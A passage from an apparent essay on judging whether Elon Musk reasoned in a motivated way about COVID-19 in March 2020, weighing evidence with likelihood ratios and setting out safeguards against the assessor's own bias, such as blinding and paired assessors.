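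The most useful evidence to look for concerns the starting odds and the double standard, because they matter most to a sceptic. Musk may have told friends or colleagues in January, before the virus threatened Tesla, what he expected of it. Tesla's planners may have prepared projections that he read or declined to read. The ratio for the double standard should rise well above 3 if he had seen a chart by date of diagnosis on 18 March and shared the misleading one instead, and fall towards 1 if somebody sent him the misleading chart without the CDC's warning.

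Counting the clues separately would have hidden most of this uncertainty. If each of the four faulty arguments had a ratio of 3, the probability would be 99%, and none of the changes in the table would bring it below 90%.

### The assessor's own bias

Musk is hard to assess neutrally. Many people have admired or disliked him for reasons unrelated to March 2020, and an assessor with strong feelings about him can shift every ratio slightly in the same direction without noticing. Raising each of the three ratios in the calculation by a third, to 1.6, 4 and 0.93, would lift the result from 72% to 86%.

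People can feel impartial and still be biased. In surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how this tendency could have affected their ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate. In another study, people took a test and then judged its quality, or explained their results, in ways that suited their own scores. They saw the bias in a peer's self-serving account but not in their own.

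Someone assessing motivated reasoning is in much the same position as those participants. The procedure does not remove the problem, since Otzipka and Volbert found that listing rival explanations in a table did not significantly reduce experts' slant. But some safeguards make the slant easier to detect.

One way to check for bias in the assessor is to hide Musk's name. A colleague can rewrite the record so that it concerns "the head of a manufacturing company", paraphrase the famous tweets, and ask somebody else to choose the ratios. That person may still recognise Musk from the rocket company and the million-dollar bet. If so, the colleague can also ask for ratios in a matching case with the opposite error, such as a modeller who had warned of disaster for years and misread a chart as showing a surge. If the assessor gives the same fault a ratio of 3 for the carmaker and 1.5 for the modeller,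 the assessor has a double standard to explain.

Assessors should also write down each ratio, and the reason for it, before multiplying any of them. Otherwise they may be tempted to adjust a ratio until the total feels right.

The best check is probably a second assessor with opposite sympathies. For example, someone who admires Musk and opposed lockdowns might be paired with someone who dislikes him and supported them. Both should use the same dated evidence but choose their ratios separately. If they differ only over the double standard, with one at 3 and the other at 1.5, they can publish both results, 72% and 56%, or take the geometric mean of the two ratios, about 2.1, which gives 64%. Before averaging, they should find out why they disagree. Perhaps one assumes that Musk saw the warning on the CDC chart and the other assumes that he didn't. They can then look for the image he posted.
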